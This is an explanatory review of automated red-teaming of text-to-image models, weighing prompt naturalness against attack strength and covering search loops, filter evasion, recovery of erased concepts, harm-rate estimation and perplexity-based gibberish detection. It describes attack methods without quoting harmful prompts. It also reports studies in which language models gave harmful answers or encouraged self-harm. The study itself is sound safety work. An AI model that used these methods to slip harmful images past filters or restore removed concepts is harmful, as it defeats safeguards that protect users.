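# Naturalness and Attack Strength in Automatically Discovered Image Prompts

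## What discovered image prompts are, and three senses of "natural"

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Midjourney and the image tools in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone make 4 billion images a week. Such models can also produce gory, sexual or hateful pictures. Developers and outside researchers look for these failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and they have automated much of the work. A search program tries one prompt after another and keeps the discovered prompts, which are those whose images score as harmful or wrong.

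Some discovered prompts read like requests anyone might make. Others are gibberish prompts, which contain tokens or strings that form no meaningful language. The difference matters because researchers use discovered prompts as evidence about both accidental harm, where someone receives a harmful image without seeking it, and deliberate misuse. A researcher who worries about accidents has reason to insist on natural wording, but may get weaker attacks. Whether natural wording weakens attacks, and by how much, depends on what "natural" and "strong" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

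### From prompt to picture

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder then converts the tokens into an embedding, an array of numbers that represents their content. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP for this step, according to *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023). CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, using the embedding to steer each step towards an image that fits the text. Some current systems are structured differently. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation directly into its chat model GPT-4o, whereas its earlier DALL·E models were separate, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

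An encoder of this type produces numbers for any string, whether or not it makes sense, which is why gibberish can steer a picture.

Because the starting noise is random, one prompt also gives many different pictures, and a prompt that produces an unwanted image once may not do so again. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) measured this variety in Stable Diffusion XL, Imagen and DALL·E 3. Longer prompts tended to give more similar pictures (a rank correlation of 0.30 between word count and similarity), and "tomato" gave less variety than "saw", which has several meanings.

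### Where safeguards act

A text filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image, and an image filter checks the image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes both. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. A separate monitor then checks all text and images that go into the image tool, as well as the tool's output.

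Text and image filters catch different violations. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Images 2.0 reports a test on 3,112 images, generated from prompts that the company had written to break its own rules. An automated grader judged 685 of the images (22.0%) to be violations. The text check caught 529 of these, the image check caught 598, and both missed 27. The image check alone caught 129, whose prompts had passed the text check but produced images that broke the rules. OpenAI warns that the test prompts do not represent ordinary requests.

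Some systems also rewrite the prompt, so the image is generated from different words than the user typed. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro often alters a risky prompt to produce a milder image, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends to either block the request or let a harmful image through.

Concept removal, or concept erasure, changes a model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) gives the example of a model that can no longer draw cars or the style of Van Gogh but still handles unrelated prompts normally. Some methods retrain part of the model. *TEA* (2026) explains that the effect lasts, but the training takes a lot of computation and can spoil unrelated images. Other methods edit a few weights by formula, or steer the computation while the picture forms. They avoid retraining but remain vulnerable to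 adversarial prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats attacks on concept removal as a separate field and sorts them by how much access the attacker has to the model's internals. The attacker wants a prompt that makes the model draw the removed concept, such as a car, and it may not matter whether the prompt openly mentions it.

### The search loop

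Suppose a tester wants prompts that put a bicycle in the picture without asking for one. An automated search goes round four steps:

1. It proposes a prompt, say "a canal in Amsterdam at dawn".
2. It sends the prompt to the image model and collects a few images.
3. It scores them, here with a detector that looks for bicycles.
4. It revises the prompt in light of the score, perhaps by adding a railing along the canal, and starts again.

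Put a harm classifier in place of the bicycle detector and this is automated red-teaming.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, write the loop down formally. Let $G$ be the image model and $h_t$ the history at round $t$: every earlier prompt, its image, and a judge's feedback on both. A policy $\Pi$ turns the history into the next prompt, $x_t = \Pi(h_t)$. Over $N$ rounds the search tries to maximize

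$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Phi(x_t, G(x_t)),$$

where $\Phi$ equals 1 if the prompt appears safe and the image is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The feedback that guides the search is formally separate from $\Phi$, which only counts successes. In practice the separation can be thin. Ma and colleagues use the model Gemma 3 to guide the search and also as one of three judges that count its successes, so the search may partly learn what Gemma 3 in particular will flag.

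The scoring formula strongly affects what the prompts look like. In the same system, the judge rates image and text for harmfulness from −1 to 1, and the search combines the ratings as $0.8\,s_{\text{image}} - 0.2\,s_{\text{text}}$. An image rated 0.9 scores 0.82 if its prompt looks innocent (−0.5), but only 0.54 if the prompt is also rated 0.9. A search that scored only the image would rank the two prompts equally.

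Searches also differ in how they revise a prompt, and some do it by choosing individual tokens. With access to the model's internals, a program can estimate how the score would change if it swapped one token for another, make the most promising swap, and repeat. Ma and colleagues place P4D and MMA-Diffusion among these gradient-guided methods, and describe them as strong but impractical against commercial systems, whose internals outsiders cannot see. Token search does not always need that access. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, mention an attack that altered tokens to get past the filters of DALL·E 2, a closed model. Unless the tester adds a reward for grammar, the best-scoring string may well be gibberish.

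In other searches, a language model writes whole prompts, so they tend to be readable sentences. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report readable prompts with the lowest perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) of the methods they compared, at nearly a thousand times the speed. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) starts with human-written prompts and uses four language models to expand the collection 28-fold.

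The division is not strict. In Ma and colleagues' system, a language model writes the prompt, but the search influences its choice of each token. A token with a high average score in earlier rounds gets a boost in probability, which shrinks as the token recurs. Ma and colleagues scale this boost to the spread of the language model's own token scores to avoid breaking the grammar. A tester still has to check whether the prompts are fluent.

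### Fluent, harmless-looking, typical

"Natural" covers at least three properties. A prompt is fluent if it reads as grammatical, meaningful language, whatever it asks for. It is harmless-looking if a person or a text classifier finds nothing harmful in its wording. It is typical if an ordinary user of the image generator would be likely to type it. Researchers often switch between these meanings without noting the change. The examples below, which are either harmless or described rather than quoted, show why that is a mistake.

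| Prompt | Fluent | Harmless-looking | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plainly worded request for a gory scene | Yes | No | Depends on who uses the tool |
| "The teapot kept its own counsel while the afternoon left the room." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "milkyway in a glass bottle, 4k, unreal engine, octane render" | Only in part | Yes | Yes, in 2022 |
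| "vorp teapot xqil ndrae" | No | Yes | No |

The avocado and the Milky Way come from real logs; the teapots are inventions.

Harmless-looking is the hardest of the three senses to define, because it depends on who is judging. Quaye and colleagues ran a public contest for what they call "implicitly adversarial" prompts, whose text seems safe but whose image is not. When they mixed items with known answers into their professional raters' work, the raters averaged 92% accuracy on whether an image was safe and 82% on whether a text was. Automatic filters miss things too. In most of their tests, Ma and colleagues accept a prompt as safe if it passes OpenAI's text moderation tool; when they attack a commercial service, they use that service's own filter. Yet one prompt that passed a filter, and that they print as an example of the "implicit" kind, openly describes a bloody medical accident, which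 few readers would call innocent.

Typicality depends on the user distribution, meaning how often real users type each prompt, and grammar is a poor guide to it. Much of the evidence comes from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of 14 million images with the prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counted the terms in DiffusionDB and found that the most common was the comma, which appeared in 1,689,552 of 2,208,019 prompts, or 77%. Users name a subject and then add many qualifiers. In the Milky Way prompt, which 16 different people submitted, "4k" is a screen resolution and the last two items are graphics software whose names users add to get a certain look. Another real prompt reads "pizza the hut, akira, gorillaz, poster, high quality".

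Such prompts are common. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* analysed a random sample of 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts and found that keywords made up 49% of the average prompt. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* found that prompts on Lexica, a website where people share them, averaged 237 characters. The subject took up 56 of these, and about 11 modifiers took up the rest. Users may have had some reason to write like this, since Xie and colleagues found that longer prompts earned slightly higher ratings for their images, with a correlation of about 0.2. A fluency test based on ordinary prose could easily give such a prompt a low score, even though it is typical of what Stable Diffusion users typed in 2022.

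How people typically prompt depends on the tool and the year, and they do not all prompt that way now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes users who edit an image over several turns of conversation, start from a template, draw a sketch, or reuse a prompt somebody else shared.

A useful measure of whether a prompt is "typical" has to be based on how closely the prompt resembles the things people type, not on whether somebody has already typed the exact words. Xie and colleagues found that under 1% of the distinct prompts in DiffusionDB came from more than one user, so almost every real prompt would be untypical if the exact words had to match.

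### What "attack strength" can mean

Attack strength is how often a prompt produces the unwanted image under a stated test, and how severe that image is. Much of the variation between published figures comes from differences between the tests.

A prompt's success rate depends on how many images are generated from it. If a prompt produces the unwanted picture with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1$, that is 27% with three images, 41% with five and 72% with twelve. Ma and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of three images is harmful, while *ART* (2024), an earlier red-teaming system, allows five. Contestants in *Adversarial Nibbler* could pick from up to twelve images, which came from several models at once. A success rate per prompt is therefore hard to interpret without the number of images, and it is never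 lower than the rate per image.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Against FLUX, Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 58.7% with Gemma 3 as judge, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard and 1.2% with Google's SafeSearch, which covers a narrower range of content and flags it more cautiously. Three trained people also rated a sample of the prompts and images. At least one rater judged the attack successful in 37% of the FLUX cases, at least two did in 11%, and all three did in 2%. They had to judge the prompt as well as the image, so some of their disagreement may be about the wording. Even so, many of the successes counted by the automatic judges were probably borderline.

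That is partly a question of severity, which a plain count doesn't measure because a smear of red paint and a massacre each add one to the total. A graded score preserves the difference if the judge's grades are accurate.

Measured success rates also depend on how filtering is counted. OpenAI's test prompts for Images 2.0 produced violations 22% of the time when counting every image the model made, and 0.9% of the time when counting only the images that would have passed the safeguards. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, 55% of the prompts passed the text filter, and 38% of all prompts both passed and produced an image that Gemma 3 classified as harmful. The success rate is therefore 38% of all prompts, or about 69% of the prompts that passed the filter.

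A prompt transfers if it also works on models other than the one on which the search found it. Testers measure transfer by running the finished prompts, unchanged, on other models. Ma and colleagues instead ran a new search against a second model, the commercial Stable Diffusion service, and reached 50% with Gemma 3 as judge. This is good evidence that the method works on more than one system, but it does not show whether any single prompt would transfer.

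## Theory: how naturalness bears on estimates of accidental harm and deliberate misuse

A search's success rate describes the prompts that the search tried. To estimate how often people receive harmful images by accident, a researcher also has to know how often people type those prompts. Estimating deliberate misuse requires a different calculation, because the attacker chooses the prompt.

### The accidental harm rate

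Let $u(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary user's request is the prompt $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the image this user receives is harmful. The accidental harm rate is the sum of the products over all prompts:

$$A = \sum_x u(x)\,h(x)$$

Requests from people who want a harmful image count as deliberate misuse and are not included in $u$. An image that a filter blocks never reaches the user, so it adds nothing to $h$.

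Suppose a service receives 100 million prompts a day and makes one image for each. If users type a certain phrase once in every million prompts, or 100 times a day, and 20% of the resulting images are harmful, the phrase causes 20 accidental harmful images a day. A gibberish prompt with a 95% harm rate that nobody types causes none, although a search that ranked prompts by harm rate would place it above the phrase.

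A phrase that rarely produces harmful images can do as much damage. If users type it once in every 10,000 prompts and 0.2% of its images are harmful, it also produces 20 harmful images a day. A search that generated three images from the phrase would have a 0.6% chance of producing a harmful one, so it would almost certainly discard the phrase.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found many such low rates when they put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, always choosing the most likely next token. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. These requests represent misuse, but a test with few samples would miss rare accidents in the same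 way.

### From a success rate to a harm rate

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a search proposes prompt $x$. With one image per prompt, the search's expected success rate is $\sum_x q(x)h(x)$. This has the same form as the accidental harm rate, but it weights each prompt by how often the search proposes it instead of how often users submit it. *ART* reports success rates of 56.25%, 57.87% and 63.31% on three open image models, using prompts that its detectors classed as safe. If those were accidental harm rates, more than half of ordinary requests would produce harmful images.

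Importance weighting corrects the mismatch. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use it to estimate failures too rare for random sampling to find. In the notation above, the identity is

$$\sum_x u(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The correction weights each prompt that the search tries by $u(x)/q(x)$. Suppose that the phrase from the example makes up 1% of a search's proposals, the gibberish prompt makes up 30%, and the rest produce harmless images. The raw success rate is $0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.30 \times 0.95$, or 28.7%. The phrase's weight is $10^{-6}/0.01 = 0.0001$, and the gibberish prompt's weight is zero. The corrected rate is therefore $0.01 \times 0.0001 \times 0.2$, or two in ten million. At 100 million prompts a day, that gives 20 images, the same as before.

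Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if someone can compute the ratios. They demonstrate this with a method adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a token-by-token search that often produces gibberish. For searches on image models, computing the ratios is the main obstacle. An adaptive search bases each proposal on everything before it, so $q(x)$ is hard to calculate. If the search's operators publish only the successful prompts, nobody else can reconstruct $q(x)$. Most exact prompts appear at most once in any log, so $u(x)$ is just as hard to measure.

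The search must also be able to propose every prompt that contributes to the harm. A search that produces only gibberish would yield an estimate of zero even if ordinary requests failed constantly. Angell and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for a model's replies by sampling from a mixture of the unsafe version and the original model, so that no possible reply has zero probability. Someone testing an image model could similarly draw some prompts from real users.

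Even then, a few very large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose users type a prompt once in 10,000 requests but the search proposes it once in 100 million, so its weight is 10,000. If it came up once in 10,000 proposals and gave a harmful image, that single result would push the estimated harm rate to 100%.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance weighting over input text often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of exactly zero. They argue that the right estimator depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate wastes auditors' time. In their experiments, a method that tended to overestimate could score best when the scoring rule heavily penalized underestimates.

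Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" because it moves towards prompts that work. It can show where a model fails, but not how likely the failure is.

### Estimates of rare behaviour in language models

The research described here on estimating rare failures concerns language models, so its methods would need adapting for images. It still helps show what a sound estimate requires.

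Wu and Hilton used three small models, of one, two and four layers, to study how often random input would make a model choose a particular next token. To get the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. The outputs they tested had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance weighting gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, but the extrapolation methods do not need to find a failing input.

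Their input distributions are far from anything people type. They drew each token independently, so their "English" inputs were jumbles of English words. Gibberish matters in this experiment because the chosen input distributions are made up of it. A harmful picture is also much harder to define than a single output token.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This corresponds to $h(x)$. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and look at the ten highest. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to forecast the share of queries more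 dangerous than any in the test.

Jones and colleagues use the forecast to calculate several kinds of risk, including the elicitation probability of the worst query and the chance that at least one of $n$ queries goes wrong, $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-h(x_i))$. That chance approaches 100% in a large enough deployment even if the accidental harm rate is tiny, so it should not be confused with that rate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

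The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues had a language model write the queries for their misuse tests. A developer could apply the method to accidental harm by starting with a random sample of real image requests and generating many pictures from each. Starting with discovered prompts would violate the assumption, even if the prompts were fluent.

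The distribution of real user prompts is unknown, so Eshra and colleagues construct an artificial one. They pick a random point in a mathematical space, convert it to a sequence of tokens using a second language model's embeddings, and submit the result as a prompt. Because they know how likely each point is, they can calculate the probability of an extreme response. For rare responses, they do this in stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, then a prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of passing all three. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive output.

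This construction does not favour grammatical text, and changing the second language model changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as reference measurements for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in use.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, instead trains language-model agents to write realistic prompts that provoke a specified behaviour. If the behaviour is very rare, nearly every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing, so Transluce samples from a separate proposal model to compute a "propensity bound", which gives the agent a smoother reward. According to 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab on *3b1b Talent*, the bound is a minimum for how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. The agents used it to find ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

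*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system of this type, which rewarded fluency because gibberish is easy to detect and defend against. That is a good reason to want fluent prompts, but it has no bearing on how often users type them. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann acknowledges that the lab's methods find situations that trigger a behaviour but do not establish how likely those situations are in the real world. Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

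### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem. A simulated car can crash in endless ways, many of which require absurd coincidences. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A program disturbs the simulation step by step, and its reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, plus a large bonus if the system fails. Improbable disturbances sharply reduce the total reward, so the search favors plausible routes to failure.

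Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, apply the idea to language models. An attacking model adds text to a harmless Reddit conversation, a defending model continues it, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 scores the result. If $a$ is the attacker's text, $r$ is the reply and $H$ is the classifier's score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the attacker learns to maximize

$$\alpha H(r) + \zeta H(a,r) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{defender}}(a)}{\text{length}(a)}.$$

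The last term rewards text with low perplexity, given the conversation so far, and $\gamma$ controls how much this counts.

With $\gamma$ at 0.25, 39.0% of replies from Llama-3.1 8B were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative. The attacker's text had an average log perplexity of 3.67, compared with 3.07 for text from an untuned model and 4.42 for text from AdvPrompter, a competing attack. When Hardy and colleagues reduced $\gamma$ to optimize more purely for harm, perplexity rose. But they found that lower-perplexity attacks were more successful, for their own method and the others.

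These two findings are compatible. A search that rewards only harm drifts towards strange text, but that text is not necessarily the most effective. Natural wording can therefore limit what a search finds without weakening each prompt.

ASTPrompter comes closer to the accidental harm rate than a search that ignores likelihood. But its likelihood term measures how likely the defending model is to write the text, while the accidental harm rate depends on how likely a user is to write it. A comparison set of human-written provocations had a log perplexity of 4.28, which made it less likely under the defending model than the machine's attacks. Text with low perplexity can also still look harmful, since Hardy and colleagues warn that many of their attacks contain stereotypes or sexual material.

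Prompts with the same perplexity can also have very different probabilities, because perplexity is averaged over length. If a five-token prompt and a twenty-token prompt both have a perplexity of 20, the model gives the first a probability of about one in 3 million and the second about one in $10^{26}$.

### When exact prompts rarely recur

The accidental harm rate is a sum over all failing prompts, and even the likeliest one may contribute a negligible amount. Because exact prompts rarely recur, a critic could object that a discovered prompt, even a fluent one, is as irrelevant to ordinary users as gibberish.

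The objection is correct about exact strings, so the probabilities have to apply to classes of similar prompts. Divide all requests into classes that do not overlap. Let $U(k)$ be the share of user requests in class $k$ and $\bar h(k)$ the average harm rate of the requests that users make in that class. Then

$$A = \sum_k U(k)\,\bar h(k).$$

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for classes of queries. They argue that optimizing individual queries produces highly tuned wording that is unlikely to occur even in a large deployment. Their program proposes a description of a class, such as "The query asks about disadvantages of Paris" combined with a request for a specific number of disadvantages. A second model writes varied queries that fit the description, and a third scores the tested model's answers. For this class, several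 answers contained hostile generalizations about migrants.

The search can change the description of a category of queries but cannot tune the wording of individual queries, which keeps them natural. Rahn and colleagues trained the category and query generators on public collections of real queries, such as WildChat. Across seven language models and twelve rules of conduct, their searches found categories that led to worse behavior than those found by random sampling.

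They note that users will encounter violations if a class is rare but often goes wrong, or common but occasionally goes wrong. The score they maximize covers only the severity of violations within a class. Estimating accidental harm would also require knowing the class's share of traffic.

A discovered prompt's harm rate should not be used as the rate for its whole class of prompts. Suppose bicycles are the unwanted content and Amsterdam canal scenes make up one in 10,000 requests. A search finds a canal prompt that produces a bicycle 90% of the time, while users' canal prompts average 20%. At 100 million requests a day, users would get 2,000 unwanted bicycles, but applying the discovered prompt's rate to the class would give an estimate of 9,000. Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewrites of a query can change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The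 search also kept this prompt because it scored well, so part of its 90% may be luck, and a tester should measure it again with fresh images.

Grouping a gibberish prompt with other nonsensical prompts does little to help estimate accidental harm. Some people do type nonsense, through misspellings or accidental keystrokes, so such prompts make up a nonzero share of use. But the search selected its string from a vast number of alternatives because it was unusually effective, so there is no reason to expect the same harm rate from random nonsense.

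### Deliberate misuse

An attacker can type something that no other user has ever typed, so $u(x)$ drops out of the calculation. What matters is the best prompt the attacker can find for a given cost. If $F(c)$ is the set of prompts findable at cost $c$, the strength of the attack is

$$M(c) = \max_{x \in F(c)} h(x),$$

where $h$ now refers to the system the attacker wants to use and counts only images of what the attacker wants.

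Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, build the last condition into their system, ICER. A prompt succeeds only if a classifier scores the image as harmful and the image is sufficiently similar to the one from the original request. In the bicycle example, an attacker who wants a red bicycle in front of a church but gets a heap of scrap metal has not succeeded.

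A search's success rate affects misuse mainly through cost. If each attempt costs five cents and one in 50 yields a working prompt, the first working prompt costs $2.50 on average. If one in five works, it costs 25 cents. At these prices, the tenfold difference hardly matters to a determined attacker, and once someone publishes the prompt, others can use it for free. Getting access to a model's internals or the necessary equipment can be a bigger barrier. Chin and colleagues note that one earlier system, JailFuzzer, needs at least two high-end graphics cards.

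Transfer matters because an attacker may search on an open model and use the result on a commercial one. A prompt that works 40% of the time on the open model and 30% on the commercial one is more useful to this attacker than one that works 95% and 5% of the time. Chin and colleagues report that over 30% of ICER's prompts transferred to commercial systems such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

An attacker can also retry a prompt. One that works on 30% of images has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But retrying does not help against a text filter that always returns the same result for the same prompt. A gibberish prompt with a 95% harm rate is useless if the filter blocks it, so an attacker may accept a much lower harm rate in exchange for wording that gets through.

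### Which prompts count as evidence

*ART* argues for concentrating on ordinary users because most users are benign and would not add strange suffixes or swap words to defeat a safeguard. It also argues that harmless-looking prompts are harder to filter. The formula for accidental harm supports the first reason, since a prompt outside every class that people use contributes nothing. But *ART* tests whether prompts look harmless, which does not establish that they are typical. To collect its training prompts, its developers searched a public gallery for 81 keywords associated with harm and kept prompts whose images a detector had flagged. Real people wrote these prompts, but because they were selected for harm, they are a poor guide to how often an average request produces a harmful image.

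The distribution of user prompts can also change. If someone posts a gibberish prompt and thousands of people paste it to see what happens, its probability is no longer zero. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a reason to study failures that hardly ever occur in training.

Chin and colleagues argue that realistic misuse involves fluent prompts too, and that tests should "reflect how users might actually attempt misuse". They reason partly that filters can use published methods to detect incoherent text, so an attacker needs readable prompts. This is persuasive for a service that uses such a filter, although they acknowledge that commercial filters are opaque. It is much weaker for someone running an open model at home, who can leave the filter out. A gibberish prompt that restores a removed concept is then as useful as a fluent one. Only with records of attackers' behaviour could we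 tell whether they in fact write fluently.

On the worst-case view, neither fluency nor frequency matters, because a single working string proves that the capability remains. If developers remove cars from a model and a meaningless string still makes it draw one, they cannot truthfully say that the model is unable to draw cars. The string does not show how often anyone will see a car, or how hard it would be for an outsider to find the string. The model may also have assembled the car from wheels, windows and other parts that it was supposed to keep. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model trained without any images of cars.

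A failed search for harmful image prompts proves much less than a successful one, because it cannot show that no such prompts exist, fluent or otherwise. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. No feasible search could find an input that gives a chosen code, yet such inputs may exist, and the chance that a random input produces that code is easy to estimate.

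## Automatic measures: perplexity and gibberish detectors

A search can produce thousands of prompts, too many for people to read, so researchers usually score naturalness with software. The two common tools are perplexity and gibberish detectors, the latter being classifiers trained to tell meaningful text from nonsense. Both measure fluency at best and give odd results on the prompts people write for image generators.

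### How perplexity works

A language model reads text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a language model assigns the five tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is one in 20,000, and the perplexity is the fifth root of 20,000, or about 7.2. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between seven equally likely tokens at each step. If the third token's probability drops to one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 63.

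The same bizarre token would barely register in a longer text. In a 50-token prompt with a perplexity of 7.2, the same change would raise the score only to about 9. This dilution matters because many token searches leave a human-written request intact and add a searched string to it. If 50 human-written tokens have a perplexity of 100 and the 15 searched tokens after them have a perplexity of 2,000, the whole prompt scores

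$$\exp\left(\frac{50\log 100 + 15\log 2000}{65}\right) \approx 200.$$

A filter that blocks everything above 400 would let this prompt through, although the searched part is five times over the limit.

One remedy is to score the text in pieces. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) cuts each prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk scores too high. In the example, a chunk from the searched part would score about 2,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token separately, taking its neighbours into account. With short chunks, however, one unusual name can push a harmless prompt over the limit.

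### Why scores from different papers do not compare

A text's perplexity depends on the language model used to score it. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, scored one set of gibberish prompts with two language models and got median perplexities of 6.8 million and 24,000. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) treats such scores as incomparable across models and proposes a common measure based on how often short runs of tokens occur.

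Changing the scoring model can also change whose writing gets flagged. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity to detect machine-written text. Its false-alarm rate rose by about six percentage points when GPT-2 replaced GPT-Neo as the scorer. GPT-2 was trained on narrower, more English-centred text.

Part of the problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. The perplexity of such a model equals the size of its vocabulary, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would look more than three times worse than one with 30,000, even though neither has learned anything.

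Tokenizers can also make strange text look ordinary. Suppose a tokenizer splits a rare character into three tokens with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.5. The first token is unlikely, but the other two are easy to guess once it has appeared, so the perplexity is 34 per token but 40,000 per character. For this reason, Al-Lawati and colleagues use character-level perplexity when they compare different families of prompts.

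Schaeffer and Koyejo show that dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, still favours some tokenizers. For English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two different tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. In English, where a character is usually one byte, that is nearly a twofold difference in character-level perplexity.

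A few extreme scores can also distort the mean. If nine prompts score 100 and a tenth scores 50,000, the mean is 5,090 and the median is 100. Token searches produce many such extremes. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the variance for each rival method was more than 5,000 times that of AutoPrompt's readable prompts. A mean in the thousands may therefore describe a handful of very strange prompts better than the rest.

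A perplexity figure is most useful when compared with that of a human-written reference set, computed with the same model and the same kind of average. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of reference set.

### What a gibberish detector learns

A gibberish detector learns from examples that somebody has already labelled. One that researchers have used on image prompts is madhurjindal's *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, which adapts DistilBERT, a small network that had already learned general patterns of English. For each text it gives a probability for each of four labels. The detector's description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, defines them as follows:

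| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The individual words mean nothing | "dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd" |
| Word salad | The words mean something, but the phrase does not | "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" |
| Mild gibberish | Errors in part of the sentence spoil its meaning | "Madhur study in a teacher" |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | "I love this website" |

Users of the detector decide which labels count as gibberish. If one user accepts only clean text and another rejects only noise, they can report very different gibberish rates for the same prompts.

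The detector labeled 97.4% of its validation examples correctly. But its developer built it to screen messages to chatbots, where one can reasonably expect whole sentences, and image prompts often aren't sentences. The word-salad example looks a lot like the real prompt "pizza the hut, akira, gorillaz, poster, high quality". That list meant something to the person who wrote it, but the detector has no label for meaningful lists.

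### Human prompts that score as gibberish

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to human and machine prompts while testing five methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In its system, BEAP, a language model writes ten versions of a request at a time. It then receives scores for whether the removed concept appeared, how well the image matched the original request and how good the image looked, and tries again for up to ten rounds. In the full version, the language model also receives a list of words that a text encoder places close to the removed concept.

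BEAP was compared with Ring-A-Bell, which evolves a string of tokens so that its text-encoder embedding resembles that of the removed concept, with no reward for grammar. The human-written reference was 200 prompts from I2P, a set of real users' prompts that researchers collected using harm-related search terms.

| Prompts | Flagged as gibberish | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, written by people | 51% | 505 |
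| Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 4,736 |
| BEAP without the word list | 33% | 653 |
| BEAP | 26% | 569 |

Both measures easily distinguish Ring-A-Bell's strings from the other prompts. BEAP's prompts score as much more natural than human-written ones on the gibberish detector, but slightly less natural on perplexity.

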